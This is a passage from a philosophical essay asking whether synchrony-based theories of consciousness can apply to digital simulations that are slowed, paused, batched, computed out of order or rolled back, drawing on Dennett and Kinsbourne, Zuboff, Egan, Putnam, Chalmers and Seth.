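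Other simulations run faster than real time. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* that they ran a standard model of a square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons, 22.7 times faster than real time. They used four Graphcore processors, which are chips made for machine learning. SpiNNaker at first had to run the same model 20 times slower than real time to compute it in 0.1 ms steps. It reached real time only after programmers redistributed the work on synapses to suit this model.

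Suppose each of these simulations included the units for red, square and green, with red and square spiking 1 ms apart and red and green 12.5 ms apart in simulated time. The physical times would be:

| Simulation | Real-time factor | One 40 Hz cycle | Red to square | Red to green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 32 | 800 ms | 32 ms | 400 ms |
| Cortical model, SpiNNaker at first | 20 | 500 ms | 20 ms | 250 ms |
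| Cortical model, SpiNNaker later | 1 | 25 ms | 1 ms | 12.5 ms |
| Cortical model, Graphcore | 0.044 | 1.1 ms | 0.04 ms | 0.55 ms |

A fixed window of 5 ms gives the right grouping only at a factor of 1. On Fugaku it separates red from square, and on the Graphcore chips it puts red and green together. In general, if *s* is the real-time factor, a window *w* works only when

s × 1 ms ≤ w < s × 12.5 ms

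For a 5 ms window, *s* must be above 0.4 and no higher than 5, so the simulation can run up to five times slower than real time or just under 2.5 times faster.

Schöfmann's team checked their fast version against NEST, a simulator for ordinary processors, by comparing measures such as firing rates, correlations and the intervals between spikes. The two versions need not produce identical spikes, but a neuroscientist who saw only the simulated recordings would have trouble telling which ran faster. On the fixed-window reading, one version could still meet the timing requirement while the other failed it. A defender could accept this, or could let the window stretch to 160 ms on Fugaku. But the window would then be defined in simulated time, and the requirement would no longer specify any particular physical duration.

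Slowing the program is less of a problem for the receiver reading. Slowing stretches the gap between two spikes and the simulated cell's time constant by the same factor, and the cell's response depends only on their ratio. So at any speed, the cell fires for red and square but not for red and green.

This works only if the receiver slows down too. If the simulated units were wired to a living neuron with a time constant of 10 ms and the same threshold of 1.5*A* as before, red and square would reach it 32 ms apart at Fugaku's speed. They would produce only 1.04*A*, and the neuron wouldn't fire. At the Graphcore speed, red and green would arrive 0.55 ms apart, produce 1.95*A*, and make it fire. On the receiver reading, whether the same simulated spikes count as together can therefore depend on the receiver.

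Slowing a simulation uniformly makes little difference on the instant reading, because states that overlap at full speed still overlap when slowed. On Fugaku, the voltage changes for red and green would overlap for 480 ms of every 800 ms cycle, the same proportion as in a brain, so the overlap still does not separate the two objects. Speed makes no difference on the stored-phase reading.

Analogue chips such as BrainScaleS-2 use circuits that imitate neurons directly, and the physics of those circuits sets their speed. If such a chip ran a thousand times faster than a brain, a 5 ms window would contain two hundred cycles and would fail as it did for the chip of coupled oscillators.

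### Stopping the program

A digital simulation can also be paused. Suppose the program halts for an hour just after red's spike and resumes 1 ms of simulated time before square's effect is due. The stored voltage doesn't leak during the hour, because leaking is something the program computes. When square's spike takes effect, about 0.90*A* of red's contribution remains, and the cell fires at 1.90*A*, as it would have without the pause. A brain couldn't do this, and neither could the analogue chip, since the charge in its circuits would drain away.

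Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, explains why brains have to keep going. A child catching a ball or a mouse running from a cat cannot stop midway, and the ball or the cat would keep moving even if they could. A simulated mouse can be paused without this problem if its simulated cat is paused at the same time.

On the fixed-window reading, the hour's pause separates red and square, though an observer inside the simulation could not notice. On the instant reading, if stored values can be ingredients of experience, the pause instead makes red and square co-instantiated for an hour, which again raises the problem of Pruss's computer with the broken clock. The easiest view to defend is that the pause makes no difference to the experience. This fits the receiver reading as long as a number held in memory during the pause can count as the receiver.

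### Two users on one chip

Batching also separates physical coincidence from simulated coincidence. A large network has to fetch each layer's weights from memory before using them, so processing several inputs per fetch is more efficient. Suppose user A submits a picture of a red square, user B submits a picture of a green circle, and a three-layer network processes both. The table compares a batched schedule with a pipelined one, in which different parts of the hardware work on successive layers.

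| Physical step | Batched: A | Batched: B | Pipelined: A | Pipelined: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | layer 1 | layer 1 | layer 1 | – |
| 2 | layer 2 | layer 2 | layer 2 | layer 1 |
| 3 | layer 3 | layer 3 | layer 3 | layer 2 |
| 4 | – | – | – | layer 3 |

If the units for colour and shape are in layer 2, the batched schedule makes red, square, green and circle all active in step 2, although green and circle come from B's unrelated picture. Layer 3, which uses A's red and square to produce an answer for A, is never active at the same time as those two units. In the pipelined schedule, A's red and square are active during the early processing of B's picture.

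Neither schedule changes the answers. If B logs off, A's numbers stay the same, apart from possible rounding differences, but many of the events that coincided with A's processing no longer occur. If physical coincidence determined what belonged to one experience, the events grouped with A's processing could change with how busy the service was. Batching also complicates Bennett's concurrency capacity. A batch of 64 inputs has 64 times as many active contributors as one input, but none of the extra ones helps to process A's picture. His requirement of causal exchange would exclude them, and it seems to be the only part of his account that would.

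The stored-phase reading also can't establish on its own where one candidate mind ends and another begins. In a network that stores phases, A's red and B's green might both have a phase of 0°. The phases alone don't rule out that they form a single object, but they don't form one, because the next layer combines A's red with A's square and never with anything of B's. This is a fact about what receives the numbers, so the stored-phase reading depends on the receiver reading to separate A from B.

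In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, Derek Shiller (2025) considers clusters of graphics processors that interweave the computations for many chat responses. Without assuming that timing matters, he asks what would follow if each computation would produce consciousness when run in isolation. Drawing on debates about personal identity, he describes two options. Either many minds can be interwoven in one cluster, or the cluster can contain at most one. He finds both coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them.

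Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue in *When Counting Conscious Subjects* that the number of conscious subjects need not be a determinate whole number. That would make the question "one mind or many?" less pressing, but a timing-based theorist would still want to know whether A's red and B's green can contribute to one experience. The flow of information in the example clearly rules this out, even if it can't settle how many subjects there are.

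In a later paper, *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, Shiller (2026) describes a further difference between such clusters and brains. Shiller calls a system "enbrained" to the degree that dedicated pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of its algorithm. Each piece has to do the same job over time, for one system only. Brains score fairly well on this measure, but in a graphics processor the same cores may handle different layers and different batch members in rapid succession, and data can move around in memory while the program runs.

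This bears on what it would take for a stored phase to be physical. A brain has particular cells that respond to red, so we can ask when they fire. On a graphics processor, one core may compute red's phase now and the phase of green in someone else's simulation a moment later, while another core computes red's next phase. There may be no piece of hardware that we could follow for a whole cycle and call the red oscillator. Shiller argues that enbrainment may matter because it would limit how freely we can describe a physical system as running a given algorithm, and because some theories of personal identity depend on lasting physical parts. He doesn't claim that consciousness requires it, and he mentions that Dung and Kersten are sceptical of such requirements.

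### Later moments computed early

Even ordinary brain simulations don't keep all their parts at the same simulated time. A spike reaches its target after a delay, so a computer simulating one group of neurons can work ahead by the shortest such delay without missing any incoming spikes. Schöfmann and colleagues describe this as standard practice. If the shortest delay is 1 ms and a step is 0.1 ms, one computer may be on step 9 while another is still on step 1.

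*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) goes further, in a simulation with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. Its messages take effect after an average delay of about 76 steps. When the network between the computers has spare capacity, the program sends spikes that belong to future steps early and holds them until they are due. It also packs spikes together to fill each packet. Spikes in the same packet may therefore take effect many steps apart, and spikes that arrived at quite different times may take effect in the same step. For the receiver reading, the event that counts has to be when the program adds a spike to the simulated cell's voltage, because the packet's arrival has no effect on the cell.

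Parallel-in-time methods are bolder, since they compute later moments before the earlier ones are finished. The best-known is parareal, which Lions, Maday and Turinici published in 2001. Take the two Kuramoto units that started 90° apart and pulled each other together. Four ordinary steps bring the difference down to 47.16°. Parareal can divide these four steps between two processors:

1. A rough pass, with steps twice as long, guesses a difference of 67.08° at the halfway point and 45.97° at the end.
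2. One processor computes the first two steps properly from 90° and gets 67.31°. At the same time, the other computes the last two from the guess of 67.08° and gets 46.97°.
3. The program repeats the rough step for the second half, this time from 67.31°, and gets 46.17°. It then adds the error it found in the rough method, 46.97° − 45.97° = 1.00°, for a total of 47.17° with these rounded figures. Without the rounding, the result is 47.16°.

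A second round would give the exact stepwise result. With more processors, the program could compute dozens of stretches side by side.

In step 2, an early moment and a later moment of the same simulated system are active at the same time. A theory based on physical simultaneity would have to group the two units' early phases with their late ones. The simulated history is still in order, and a defender of the stored-phase reading can point to the finished numbers. But the program computed the halfway point twice, as 67.08° and as 67.31°, and the later result depended partly on both. It isn't obvious which computation counts as the halfway moment, or whether there were two such moments.

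### Synchrony that the program takes back

Virtual time, which David Jefferson proposed in 1985, makes the same problem harder to avoid. Lamport's method numbers events as they happen, whereas Jefferson's starts with events that already have simulated times. Each computer runs ahead on the assumption that no message with an earlier simulated time is still on its way. If one arrives, the computer goes back to a saved state and restarts from there.

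Suppose separate computers simulate red, square and a cell that receives spikes from both. Red spikes at 0 ms and square at 1 ms. The receiving cell adds up the spikes and fires. Then square's computer gets a late message about an inhibitory spike at 0.5 ms, which should have kept square silent. It rolls back, recomputes, and sends an "antimessage" to cancel the spike it had sent. The receiving cell's computer also rolls back. In the finished simulation, red and square never fired together, and nothing later in simulated time contains any trace that they did.

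On the readings of a timing-based theory that depend on physical events, it makes no difference that the program later threw away the synchronous state. If the two spikes met the requirement when the machine computed them, a later message can't change that. The same is true on the receiver reading, because red and square did jointly make a cell fire.

A defender of the stored-phase reading has a harder choice, because that reading requires *correct* relations among phases. It seems better to say that a discarded state counts if an identical state would have counted had the program kept it. If "correct" instead means that the relations agree with the finished simulation, the discarded state doesn't count, and whether there was an experience can depend on a later event. Suppose two runs are identical until ten minutes of physical time after the cell fired, when the late message arrives in one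 run but not in the other. Whether there was an experience ten minutes earlier would then depend on something that hadn't happened yet.

This answer implies that the simulated subject might have had an experience it could never remember or report, and that a program that rolled back often might produce many more experiences than its finished history contains. Some theories can avoid part of this problem. Crick and Koch, for example, tied awareness to working memory. If the program rolls back 20 ms of simulated time, a defender of their theory can say that the red square didn't stay in memory long enough for the subject to become aware of it. The defender can't say this if the program rolls back several seconds.

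### Phases without a history

Some programs can skip the intermediate moments entirely. If the two Kuramoto units change continuously instead of in steps, the difference between them, starting from 90°, is

δ(t) = 2 arctan(e^(−2t))

At *t* = 0.1 this is 78.6°, close to the 78.5° that the stepwise program computed. A program can put *t* = 1 into the formula and get a difference of 15.4° without computing anything in between. It could also compute the difference at *t* = 5 before the one at *t* = 1.

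Most networks of many Kuramoto units have no formula this simple, but *Image segmentation with traveling waves in an exactly solvable recurrent neural network* (2023) describes a larger system with an exact solution. Each unit's state is a complex number, and the network uses traveling waves to separate objects in images, with the same fixed weights for every image. The solution serves mainly to explain how the network does this, but it also means that a program could compute the phases at a chosen time directly.

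The stored-phase reading is most vulnerable to objection here. The program can calculate the phases at *t* = 1 in ten thousand small steps or with a single formula, and their relation is correct either way. But the formula gives the result of the units' interaction without either unit acting on the other. If correct relations are enough, this difference shouldn't matter, and a printed table of phases would also be enough.

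A defender can exclude the table by requiring the stored phases to produce one another, step by step, through the rule that couples them. This requirement would also exclude the direct solution, and it seems reasonable, since the neuroscientists were all interested in cells that affect each other. But the requirement gives up the claim that the relations alone are sufficient. The formula is a problem for the physical readings too, because one evaluation can write both phases to memory within nanoseconds. The phases are then close together in time and co-instantiated, but the causal exchange that Bennett requires is missing.

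### Between one token and the next

Language models usually have no simulated time. They compute each new token (a word or part of a word) separately. A token has a position in the sequence but no duration, so a real-time factor doesn't apply.

Shanahan, writing about chatbots available in early 2024, points out that the computer can suspend this process indefinitely after any token and do something else in the meantime. It can also pause between turns of the conversation or, in principle, halfway through a token. The eventual text is the same in every case. If "red" comes before a pause and "square" after it, the model can still use both to choose the next token, because the conversation so far is part of its input. The two words can therefore count as together on the receiver reading even if an hour separates them, but not on a fixed-window reading.

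Shanahan argues that a language model's experience, if it had any, need not be confined to isolated instants just because its computation stops and starts. The computation takes account of the text that came before and is directed at the text to come, so nothing in the architecture prevents the model's "present" from having some breadth. William James thought human experience had this breadth. He compared it to a saddle, from which we look a little way into the past and the future at once, and compared a consciousness without it to the spark of a glow-worm, which lights up only the point it covers. Shanahan gives more weight to the lack of continuity in the model's input. An animal's surroundings change little from one moment to the next, whereas each token may be quite unlike the last. He suggests that the model's experience would be like a necklace of beads in random colours, on which change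 could not show up as change because there is no stable background.

He offers this as a way of speaking, not a discovery. He thinks we might come to speak of some systems as conscious and still decline to say anything about how time feels to them. A timing-based theorist doesn't have that option, because they have to specify what in the system must coincide.

The computer may also wait less than Shanahan's picture suggests. In speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up many chatbots, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model then checks them all in one pass. If the large model rejects the third token, the program discards it and every drafted token after it. By then, the large model has computed internal states for tokens that never become part of the conversation. Like parareal, speculative decoding computes later steps from guesses, and it discards some of that work,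 as virtual time does.

Shiller notes that successive responses, and even parts of one response, may run on different processors. Keeling and Street (2026) report in *What's it like to be a chat?* that Jonathan Birch appeals to this distribution in arguing that the characters people seem to meet in a chatbot are projections of the user's mind. Distribution is a serious obstacle for a theory that needs events to coincide in one place. It is a much smaller obstacle on the receiver reading, because whichever processor computes the next token has to receive the information it needs about the earlier ones.

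## Why might correct relations among stored phases be enough?

Crick and Koch, like Engel's group, thought synchrony mattered because synchronous spikes have an extra effect on the cells they reach. If synchrony matters only because of that effect, then anything else with the same effect should matter just as much, and a phase stored as a number in a computer's memory might have it.

### The argument from causal role

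Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Synchrony contributes to consciousness through its effects on the cells that receive the spikes.
2. In a simulation, the relation between stored phases has matching effects on the simulated cells.
3. The relation between stored phases therefore contributes whatever synchrony contributes.

Step 2 is the easiest to check. The leaky cell with a time constant of 10 ms fires if two spikes arrive within 6.9 ms of each other, or about 100° of a 40 Hz cycle. Its simulated counterpart follows the same rule for every pair of spikes, including pairs that never occur. If green spiked 5 ms after red instead of 12.5 ms, both cells would fire. Changing when the processor does its work would not change whether the simulated cell fires. So stored timing determines what the receiver does in the program, as physical timing does in the brain.

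The move to step 3 depends on functionalism, the view that causes and effects define a mental state, whatever it is made of. A functionalist could still reject step 1. Crick and Koch were attracted to the idea that the 40 Hz rhythm itself switches on working memory, which might involve more than the summing of spikes in single cells. But the program would then just have more effects to imitate. To block the argument, a theorist has to hold that synchrony contributes to consciousness directly, apart from anything it causes.

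### A label or a mechanism

Synchrony could play its causal role in two ways. It could be a label that other processes use to identify which units belong together, or the physical mechanism by which the units affect a receiver.

If synchrony were only a label for which features belong together, stored phases would be enough, but so would any other label. A program could store the tag 1 for red and square and the tag 2 for green and circle, and combine any units whose tags match. This would pair colours with shapes correctly without any rhythm, so timing would no longer be part of the theory. A warehouse database also tags a colour and a shape as belonging to one item, so the theorist would need something other than the tags to explain why the viewer is conscious and the database isn't.

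Synchrony is harder to replace with stored phases if it works as a mechanism. In the brain, the spikes for red and square act directly on the same cell, so no separate process looks up their phases and compares them. A spiking simulation comes fairly close to this because it adds both contributions to one stored voltage. A complex-valued network also comes fairly close when it sums its activations.

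Simple tags also can't do everything that phases do. Suppose three units have phases of 0°, 60° and 120°. The leaky cell fires for the first and second together, and for the second and third, but not for the first and third, which are more than 100° apart. Matching tags can't reproduce this pattern, because if the first tag equals the second and the second equals the third, the first must equal the third. A programmer could arrange tags in a circle and combine those that are close enough, but such tags would be phases. The causal-role argument therefore supports stored phases over other labels only if the receivers respond to how far apart the phases are, and not just to which units belong together.

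### Time without timing

In 1992 Dennett and Kinsbourne gave a more general reason to separate physical timing from experience. They distinguished the time a brain event represents from the time it occurs. Their example is the Battle of New Orleans, which British troops fought in January 1815, fifteen days after a truce had ended the war. If news of the battle reached the British commander in Calcutta on day 35 and news of the truce on day 40, he could still tell from the dates on the letters that the truce came first.

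The step number of a simulated spike gives its time in the simulation, regardless of when the program computes the spike. Dennett and Kinsbourne doubt that brains put such timestamps on their signals. They think it more plausible that the brain fits contents together, as a film editor slides a soundtrack along the pictures until the two match. Either way, the brain can represent one event as earlier than another without forming that event's representation first.

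A perception of a round shape need not be round, but the philosopher Hugh Mellor argued that to see one event precede another, a person must see the first event first. Dennett and Kinsbourne accept part of this. If a film shows a spot in two positions, the order of the frames may be the only thing that determines whether it moves left or right. The signals from the eye must therefore keep their timing until some circuit has registered the direction. After that, the content "left to right" can travel around the brain at any speed, as long as it arrives in time to guide behaviour.

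If the temporal binding hypothesis is right, the spikes for red and square have to coincide until a receiving cell has responded to them. Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument therefore doesn't show that a brain that binds features by synchrony could do without spike timing. The argument applies more directly to a program, which stores the timing with the signal from the start.

### The spot that changes colour

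Their main example is colour phi, an illusion that Kolers and von Grünau reported in 1976. A red spot flashes, and 200 ms later a green spot flashes a short distance away. Viewers report a single spot that moves across and abruptly turns green about halfway. But the brain can't have added the change to green before the green spot appeared.

Dennett and Kinsbourne consider two explanations, which they name after two ways of falsifying history:

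- On the **Stalinesque** explanation, the brain delays the experience until it has seen both spots, inserts the movement and then presents the result, like a show trial staged for the viewer.
- On the **Orwellian** explanation, the viewer first experiences two stationary spots. The brain then rewrites the memory, as the Ministry of Truth rewrites the newspapers in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

One test is to ask viewers to press a button as soon as they experience the red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect viewers to respond about as fast as if no green spot followed, which seems to rule out a 200 ms delay. But a defender of the Stalinesque explanation can say the viewers began to press before they were conscious of the spot. Both explanations can account for every report and reaction time, and the viewers themselves couldn't tell which was true.

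Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that nothing distinguishes the two. On their Multiple Drafts model, different parts of the brain settle different contents at different times, and there is no place or moment at which they all enter consciousness. Stevan Harnad, whose disagreement they mention, accepted that no measurement could determine when an experience occurs but held that there is still a fact about when it does. They disagree about whether a difference can be real if nobody could detect it, even the person having the experience.

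The puzzle about synchrony that a program later cancels is less troubling if Dennett and Kinsbourne's Multiple Drafts model is right. For a rollback of 20 ms, the puzzle may then have no answer, at least if the cancelled firing didn't affect what the simulated person went on to do or say. The puzzle remains for a rollback of several minutes, because Dennett and Kinsbourne think the ordinary distinction between experiencing and misremembering still applies over that length of time.

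They also apply their argument to theories like Crick and Koch's. They see much merit in the idea that a content becomes conscious when the brain changes state, rather than when the content arrives somewhere. But they argue that the measured simultaneity of such changes is functionally irrelevant unless the brain has mechanisms that can detect it. This is close to the receiver reading, and it counts against any theory on which simultaneity alone is enough.

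### From order to unity

Colour phi is about the order of events in experience, whereas timing-based theories are mostly about what belongs together, but the argument carries over well to binding. "The square is red" is a content, just as "the truce came first" is, and a brain or a program can represent it without two events occurring at once.

Correct relations may not be enough to unify a whole moment of experience. Suppose one person sees something red and another sees a square, and each writes down the same time. The two notes correctly represent the sights as simultaneous, but nobody has seen a red square. A third person who reads both notes can combine them, but only because both contents have reached one reader. Representing two things as simultaneous doesn't put them in one experience, so unity might be the kind of exception that Mellor took order to be.

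Dennett and Kinsbourne would probably deny that unity is a further fact. On their model, the processes that bind and compare contents are spread across the brain, so nothing has to unite their results a second time. A program that could use red and square together, to answer questions or guide a hand, would then have all the unity there is. But this defence of stored phases creates a problem for timing-based theorists. Varela and Thompson wanted synchrony to explain how a conscious moment is unified, and Bennett's Chord states a condition on such moments, so neither account would have anything to explain if there were no definite moments.

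### Neurons fired on different days

A thought experiment from 1981 removes physical timing altogether. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff, in *The Story of a Brain*, describes a young man whose body is rotting away. His scientist friends keep his brain in a bath and give him pleasant experiences by inducing the patterns of firing that normally go with them. Then a drunken watchman splits the brain in two, and the friends gradually drop the conditions under which brains usually work:

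1. **Proximity.** They plan to join the separated halves with wires.
2. **Causal connection.** The wires would add a small delay, which would garble the pattern because the rest of the brain runs at its normal speed. They instead attach a device to each half that plays back the impulses the other half would have sent.
3. **Synchronisation.** Since neither half now affects the other, they run one half on one day and the other half on another.

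At each stage a worried colleague, Cassander, asks whether the condition might be essential to the experience. The others reply that neither half could know the difference. After ten centuries, billions of people each tend a single neuron in its own bath. By then they have quietly gone back to firing the neurons in the right order, perhaps because ignoring the order would have made their work absurd.

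A man named Spoilar finally argues that if order and connection don't matter, one neuron of each type, fired once, would be enough for every experience anyone could have. Neurons of every type are already firing in everyone's head, so the project would be pointless. Worse, his own beliefs about brains might belong to such a scattered experience, in which case he would have no reason to trust them. He concludes that unless Cassander is right to some extent, physiology "reduces to absurdity".

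One can side with the scientists and conclude that timing never mattered, or with Spoilar and treat the result as a refutation. The scientists' reply is weak because the same reasoning would imply that one neuron is enough for a human experience, since a single neuron couldn't detect whether any other neuron existed either.

But the story doesn't refute the stored-phase reading, because the friends give up causal connection before they give up synchrony. Once neither half affects the other, the timing between them no longer affects what either half does. A simulation on a slow computer lacks physical synchrony but keeps the causal connection, since red's spike still helps to make the simulated cell fire. The friends could even have kept their wires if they could have slowed every other signal in the brain by the same proportion. A defender of stored phases can therefore agree with Cassander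 about step 2 and with the scientists about synchrony.

### Minds in the dust

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) takes the same idea further. Its main character, Paul Durham, experiments on a Copy, a detailed simulation of himself. In one test, the computer jumps ten seconds ahead and then computes the missing states in reverse order, and the Copy's experience seems continuous. Durham arrives at the dust theory, on which the states of a mind can be scattered anywhere in space and time and still make up one continuous experience if they fit together.

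In *The Dust Theory*, a later page of answers to readers, Egan concedes that the experiments prove nothing. The Copy's final state follows from its initial state however the computer calculates it, so the Copy would report the same thing whatever it had or hadn't experienced. Egan adds that nobody could realistically compute the state at ten seconds without computing thousands of states in between. At best, Durham could have computed those states first in some obscure code and then again in the ordinary one, so the ordinary causal sequence would still have taken place in the obscure code.

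Egan says he takes the theory "not very seriously", although he has not heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. Some readers objected that conscious states must cause one another, but he replies that, under the theory, causality is only correlation between states. His own objection is empirical. If every arrangement of dust that contained an observer were real, far more observers would find themselves among chaotic events than in a world with simple, uniform laws, but we live in an orderly world.

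That is a reasonable argument against the unrestricted theory if we can treat ourselves as typical observers. It doesn't work against someone who requires the states to produce one another, because that requirement already excludes most of the dust. A participant in the online discussion *Getting over dust theory* ignores scattered minds because nobody could interact with them, but that is only a reason not to care about them and doesn't suggest they don't exist.

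Another objection concerns where the pattern is. The essay *Dust: why I don't believe it* points out that, with a clever enough transformation, one can find any sequence of states in almost anything, even in a zero and a one. But the transformation then contains all the information that was supposed to be in the dust.

### A rock with the right phases

Hilary Putnam used a similar observation to argue against functionalism in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He claimed that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the argument as relying on the fact that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, since light and gravity from outside keep changing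 it slightly.

The construction works just as well for phases. Watch a rock for four minutes and describe its physical states as follows:

| Minute | Red and square | Green and circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 180° |
| 2 | 90° | 270° |
| 3 | 180° | 0° |
| 4 | 270° | 90° |

Here "red has a phase of 0°" means that the rock is in one of the states it went through in the first minute. Under this description the rock has the right phase relations throughout, and they change in the right order. If correct relations are enough for an experience of a red square and a green circle, and any description may supply them, the rock has that experience. Shagrir notes in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that Putnam's claim also implies that one human brain has infinitely many functional organisations, each constituting a different mind.

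One response is that the description, rather than the rock, supplies the computation. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* observes that a list of consecutive whole numbers could "implement" any computation in the same way, with each number standing for one step. Such a mapping only lists the steps. This explains why the rock is useless as a computer, but not what a real computer has that the rock lacks.

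Chalmers supplies that in two stages. First, he requires reliable transitions, meaning that if the system were in a given state, it would go on to the right next state, however it had got there. The rock fails because nothing guarantees that it would have reached the state for minute 3 if someone had moved it into the sun during minute 2. The description also leaves out states that didn't occur in those four minutes, such as one in which all four units share a phase.

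But Chalmers shows that this is still too easy to satisfy. Any object can meet the condition if it contains a clock, which advances whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock's readings can stand for the states of the actual run when the dial is at 1, for a run that starts from a state the first run missed when the dial is at 2, and so on. Every conditional is then true, although a clock with a dial is hardly a better candidate for a mind than a rock.

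His second requirement is that the states have parts. A state of what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton is a list of components, each with its own physical region, and each component's next value depends on the others according to the rule. The Kuramoto network fits this description, with each phase as a component. In the earlier example, the first unit was at 0° and the second at 90°, and the first moved forward to 5.7° in one step. The first would have stayed where it was if the second had been at 180°, and would have moved back by 5.7° if the second had been at 270°. An implementation has to get all such cases right, even though a single run may visit only a few of the 65,536 combinations possible for four units with sixteen phases each.

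The rock has no separate part for red's phase that would behave differently if the part for square's phase were changed. A printed table fails for the same reason, since changing one number doesn't change the others. The two halves of the brain in Zuboff's story also fail for this reason once the playback devices replace the wires.

### What the reply keeps and what it drops

Chalmers's account requires one state to cause the next but leaves out most of what a timing-based theorist would call timing. His definition sets no limit on how long the transition takes, and it doesn't require the events that update red and square to coincide.

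| System | Does each part depend on the others? | Do the events for red and square coincide physically? |
|---|---|---|
| Waking brain | yes | to within a few milliseconds |
| Simulation that runs 32 times too slowly | yes | no, they may be 32 ms apart |
| Zuboff's divided brain with playback, still synchronised | not across the divide | yes |
| Printed table of phases | no | nothing happens |

A system is in a combined state only when all its components have their values, so the phases must still be available together. A double-buffered memory keeps the full set available at every instant. Chalmers's account therefore requires something like co-instantiation of the stored values, but not of the activity that produces them.

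Chalmers says less about timing in a brain, where it plainly affects what happens. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, he calls mentality an "organizational invariant", meaning that it survives any change that preserves the pattern of causes among a system's parts. On this view, one can stretch a brain or move its parts without affecting the mind. Brooking objected in *Chalmers on Computation*, a seminar discussion at the University of Southampton, that electrical impulses in the brain rely heavily on timing.

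The objection is right about a brain in which only one pathway gets longer. Spikes that used to arrive together would arrive at different times, and some cells would stop firing. But Chalmers can count this as a change in causal organisation, and so not an exception to his claim, provided that the automaton describing the brain includes spikes in transit, for example as a countdown to their arrival. On this account, timing matters only through its effect on what causes what. If every delay and time constant grew in the same proportion, the organisation would stay the same.

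Miłkowski (2011) argues that this leaves out too much, because timing and other features of real implementations are crucial in cognitive research. A program that needs an hour to recognise a face doesn't explain how a person does it in a fraction of a second. Similarly, Dennett and Kinsbourne point out that even a perfectly accurate report of a missile launch is useless once it is too late to act. These are good reasons to include speed in an explanation of human behaviour, but they don't show that speed matters for experience in a simulated person whose simulated surroundings slow down as well.

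The requirement of separate regions is harder for real computers to meet. Chalmers mentions virtual memory, in which the operating system may move a value from place to place. Even double buffering moves red's phase between two lists at every step. He suggests either loosening the requirement or having the machine directly implement a more complicated automaton that stands in the right mathematical relation to the simple one. But if any relation is allowed, the description could again supply the structure, as it did for the rock. Chalmers also admits that some false implementations still pass his test. With three components, such a system would have to grow to about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size within 100 steps, so it will not arise in practice, but he thinks a complete account should exclude it.

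A deeper objection concerns states that never occur. Suppose red is never exactly in phase with green during a run, and a programmer deletes the instructions for what red should do in that case. Every physical event involved in updating the phases could stay the same, but the program would no longer implement the full automaton. It is hard to believe that the deletion could remove an experience. Tim Maudlin raised a similar worry in 1989, and Chalmers says it needs separate treatment. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a finite period every open system at least goes through the sequence of states that an automaton goes through on a particular run. If only the states that occur can matter, the rock is again a candidate for having the experience.

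A defender of stored phases could answer by appealing to actual causes instead of possibilities that never occurred. In the edited program, red's new phase still results from square's old one, through an operation that took both as inputs. In the rock, the state that stands for red's phase in minute 2 doesn't result from a separate state that stood for square's phase in minute 1. This answer seems to keep the appeal of Chalmers's reply. But it needs an account of causation that doesn't rest on what would have happened otherwise, and Egan's dust theorist would reject any such account.

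Chalmers describes his work on implementation as the easy half of the problem. The harder half is to show that minds arise from causal organisation, a claim he considers plausible but not obvious. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, rejects this claim for computers, arguing that a computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition without having it.

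## Why might the timing have to be physical?

Harnad's distinction between simulating a causal structure and having one resembles an argument by the philosopher John Searle. A computer that simulates a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and Searle saw no more reason to think that a computer that simulates a mind has one. The same argument applies to synchrony. The number 180° in a computer's memory describes the green unit's oscillation but doesn't itself oscillate, so storing it isn't enough if consciousness requires an actual oscillation.

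### A number that does not oscillate

The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a careful version of the argument in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, where he distinguishes simulating a mechanism from implementing it. Simulating a mechanism means abstracting it as a computation and running that, while implementing it means building something that shares its finer physical properties. A simulation is guaranteed to produce the thing it simulates only if computation is sufficient for that thing. Computation isn't sufficient for rain or digestion, which involve real water and real food.

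But simulating something is sometimes enough to produce it. A commenter on the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply. Seth can accept this, because he thinks intelligence is mostly about what a system does, so an accurate enough simulation of it may count as intelligence. He thinks consciousness is a different sort of property, which a computer would be guaranteed to have only if computation were sufficient for it.

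Synchrony is partly like rain, which a computer can only simulate, and partly like addition, which a computer can actually perform. The spikes that represent red and square are electrical events, and a program that stores their phases doesn't reproduce them. But their synchrony also selects which signals will affect a receiving cell, and a program can perform that selection. If the simulated cell controlled a sorting robot, the robot would put actual red squares in the right box. The argument from simulation therefore works only if synchrony contributes to consciousness as a physical process and not through the selection it achieves. The causal-role argument for stored phases depends on the opposite assumption, and neither argument provides evidence for its assumption.

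In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth writes that the difference between simulating and producing something should be as obvious for consciousness as it is for storms. But we know what makes rain wet, and nobody knows what produces experience. Seth also rejects the reply that simulated rain would feel wet to simulated people, because it presupposes that simulated people can feel anything. He is right about that, but comparing consciousness to rain already assumes that simulated people feel nothing.

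The argument also doesn't exclude a chip of coupled oscillators, whose voltages really oscillate. Seth allows that the line between simulation and implementation need not be sharp, and this chip falls on the implementation side. Anyone who rejects stored phases because they don't oscillate has to accept that the chip has synchrony, or require something more than oscillation.

### Time as part of the process

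Seth also makes an argument about time itself. An algorithm fixes only the order of its steps, so a microsecond or a million years could pass between one step and the next and it would still be the same computation. A brain can't wait like this, because its cells must work continuously to resist decay. Experience also seems to flow rather than jump from state to state. If timing is part of what a brain does, an algorithm that specifies only the order of steps leaves out part of what the brain does.

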